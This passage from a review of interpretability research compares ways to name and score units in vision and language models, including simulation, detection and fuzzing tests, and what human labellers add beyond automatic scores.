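These scores are much higher than the correlations in the crowd study, but they come from an easier test. Generated pictures of dogs can show whether the pet unit responds to dogs, but not that it also responds to cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that tests of this kind favour names that are too specific. LINE's last step may counteract this, but a broader name still needs the highest average activation to be chosen. When Zaigrajew and colleagues measured correlation on real pictures instead, Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE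 on both networks trained to recognise places.

### Descriptions of units in language models

Researchers name units in language models in similar ways, using passages of text instead of pictures, but there are too many units for people to name by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features and presents a program that uses language models to describe the features and score the descriptions.

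Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an earlier method, simulation, in 2023. A language model reads a description of a unit and predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each word of a text. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. To save money, researchers often compute the score on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the unit most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that this sampling makes correlation unreliable, because the score often fails to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

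EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses two tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model is given a description of a feature and a few passages, and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. Some of the passages activate it strongly, some weakly, and some, chosen at random, not at all. In fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

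Detection covers more of a feature's behaviour than the strongest examples do, but random passages are easy to reject. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in the financial sense. The description "the word bank" would pass nearly every test with random passages, because few of them mention a river bank. Counterexamples like those of Bouanani and colleagues would reveal the mistake.

None of these tests shows whether the feature affects what the model writes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore adds a score for whether changing a feature has an interpretable effect on the output.

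### What human labellers still add

Machines have become good at judging whether a picture shows a given concept. For *DifFRACT* (2026), annotators labelled pictures from an image generator, including some made after the researchers changed its internal features. A model that processes images and text then did the same task with the same instructions. In four of five experiments, it agreed with an annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

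All comparisons between conditions kept their direction with the machine's labels, but one effect, about the usual colours of objects, shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant. A machine can therefore be about as consistent as a person on average and still change a particular finding.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP alone worked best for budgets under 100 human ratings per name. Combining it with human ratings worked best between 100 and 1,000, and human ratings alone worked best above 1,000. The concepts in that test came from ImageNet labels and were mostly easy for SigLIP, so human ratings may be worth paying for on smaller budgets when the concepts are unusual.

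People can also check automatic scores that don't involve names. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its score for matching features between networks agreed with human judgement. Participants saw pictures that activate a feature in one network and chose which of two sets from another network matched them. They were significantly more likely to choose correctly for features with high scores.

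Crowd workers are poorly suited to some of this work. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their study may favour simple names over ones that require specialist knowledge, such as the dermatologists' "irregular streaks". An auditor might do best to let machines name all the units and ask a few experts to check the names of the units that affect the predictions most.

People can also help when the dataset has no label for the right concept. One unit that La Rosa and Gilpin examined seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K has no label for them, so the methods based on human and machine outlines both produced related concepts such as "trade name". After the researchers looked at the pictures and added the missing concepts, the program used them in its explanation, and the overlap with the unit's active regions rose. A wrong suggestion would have done little harm, because the program drops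 any concept that fits worse than the ones it already has.
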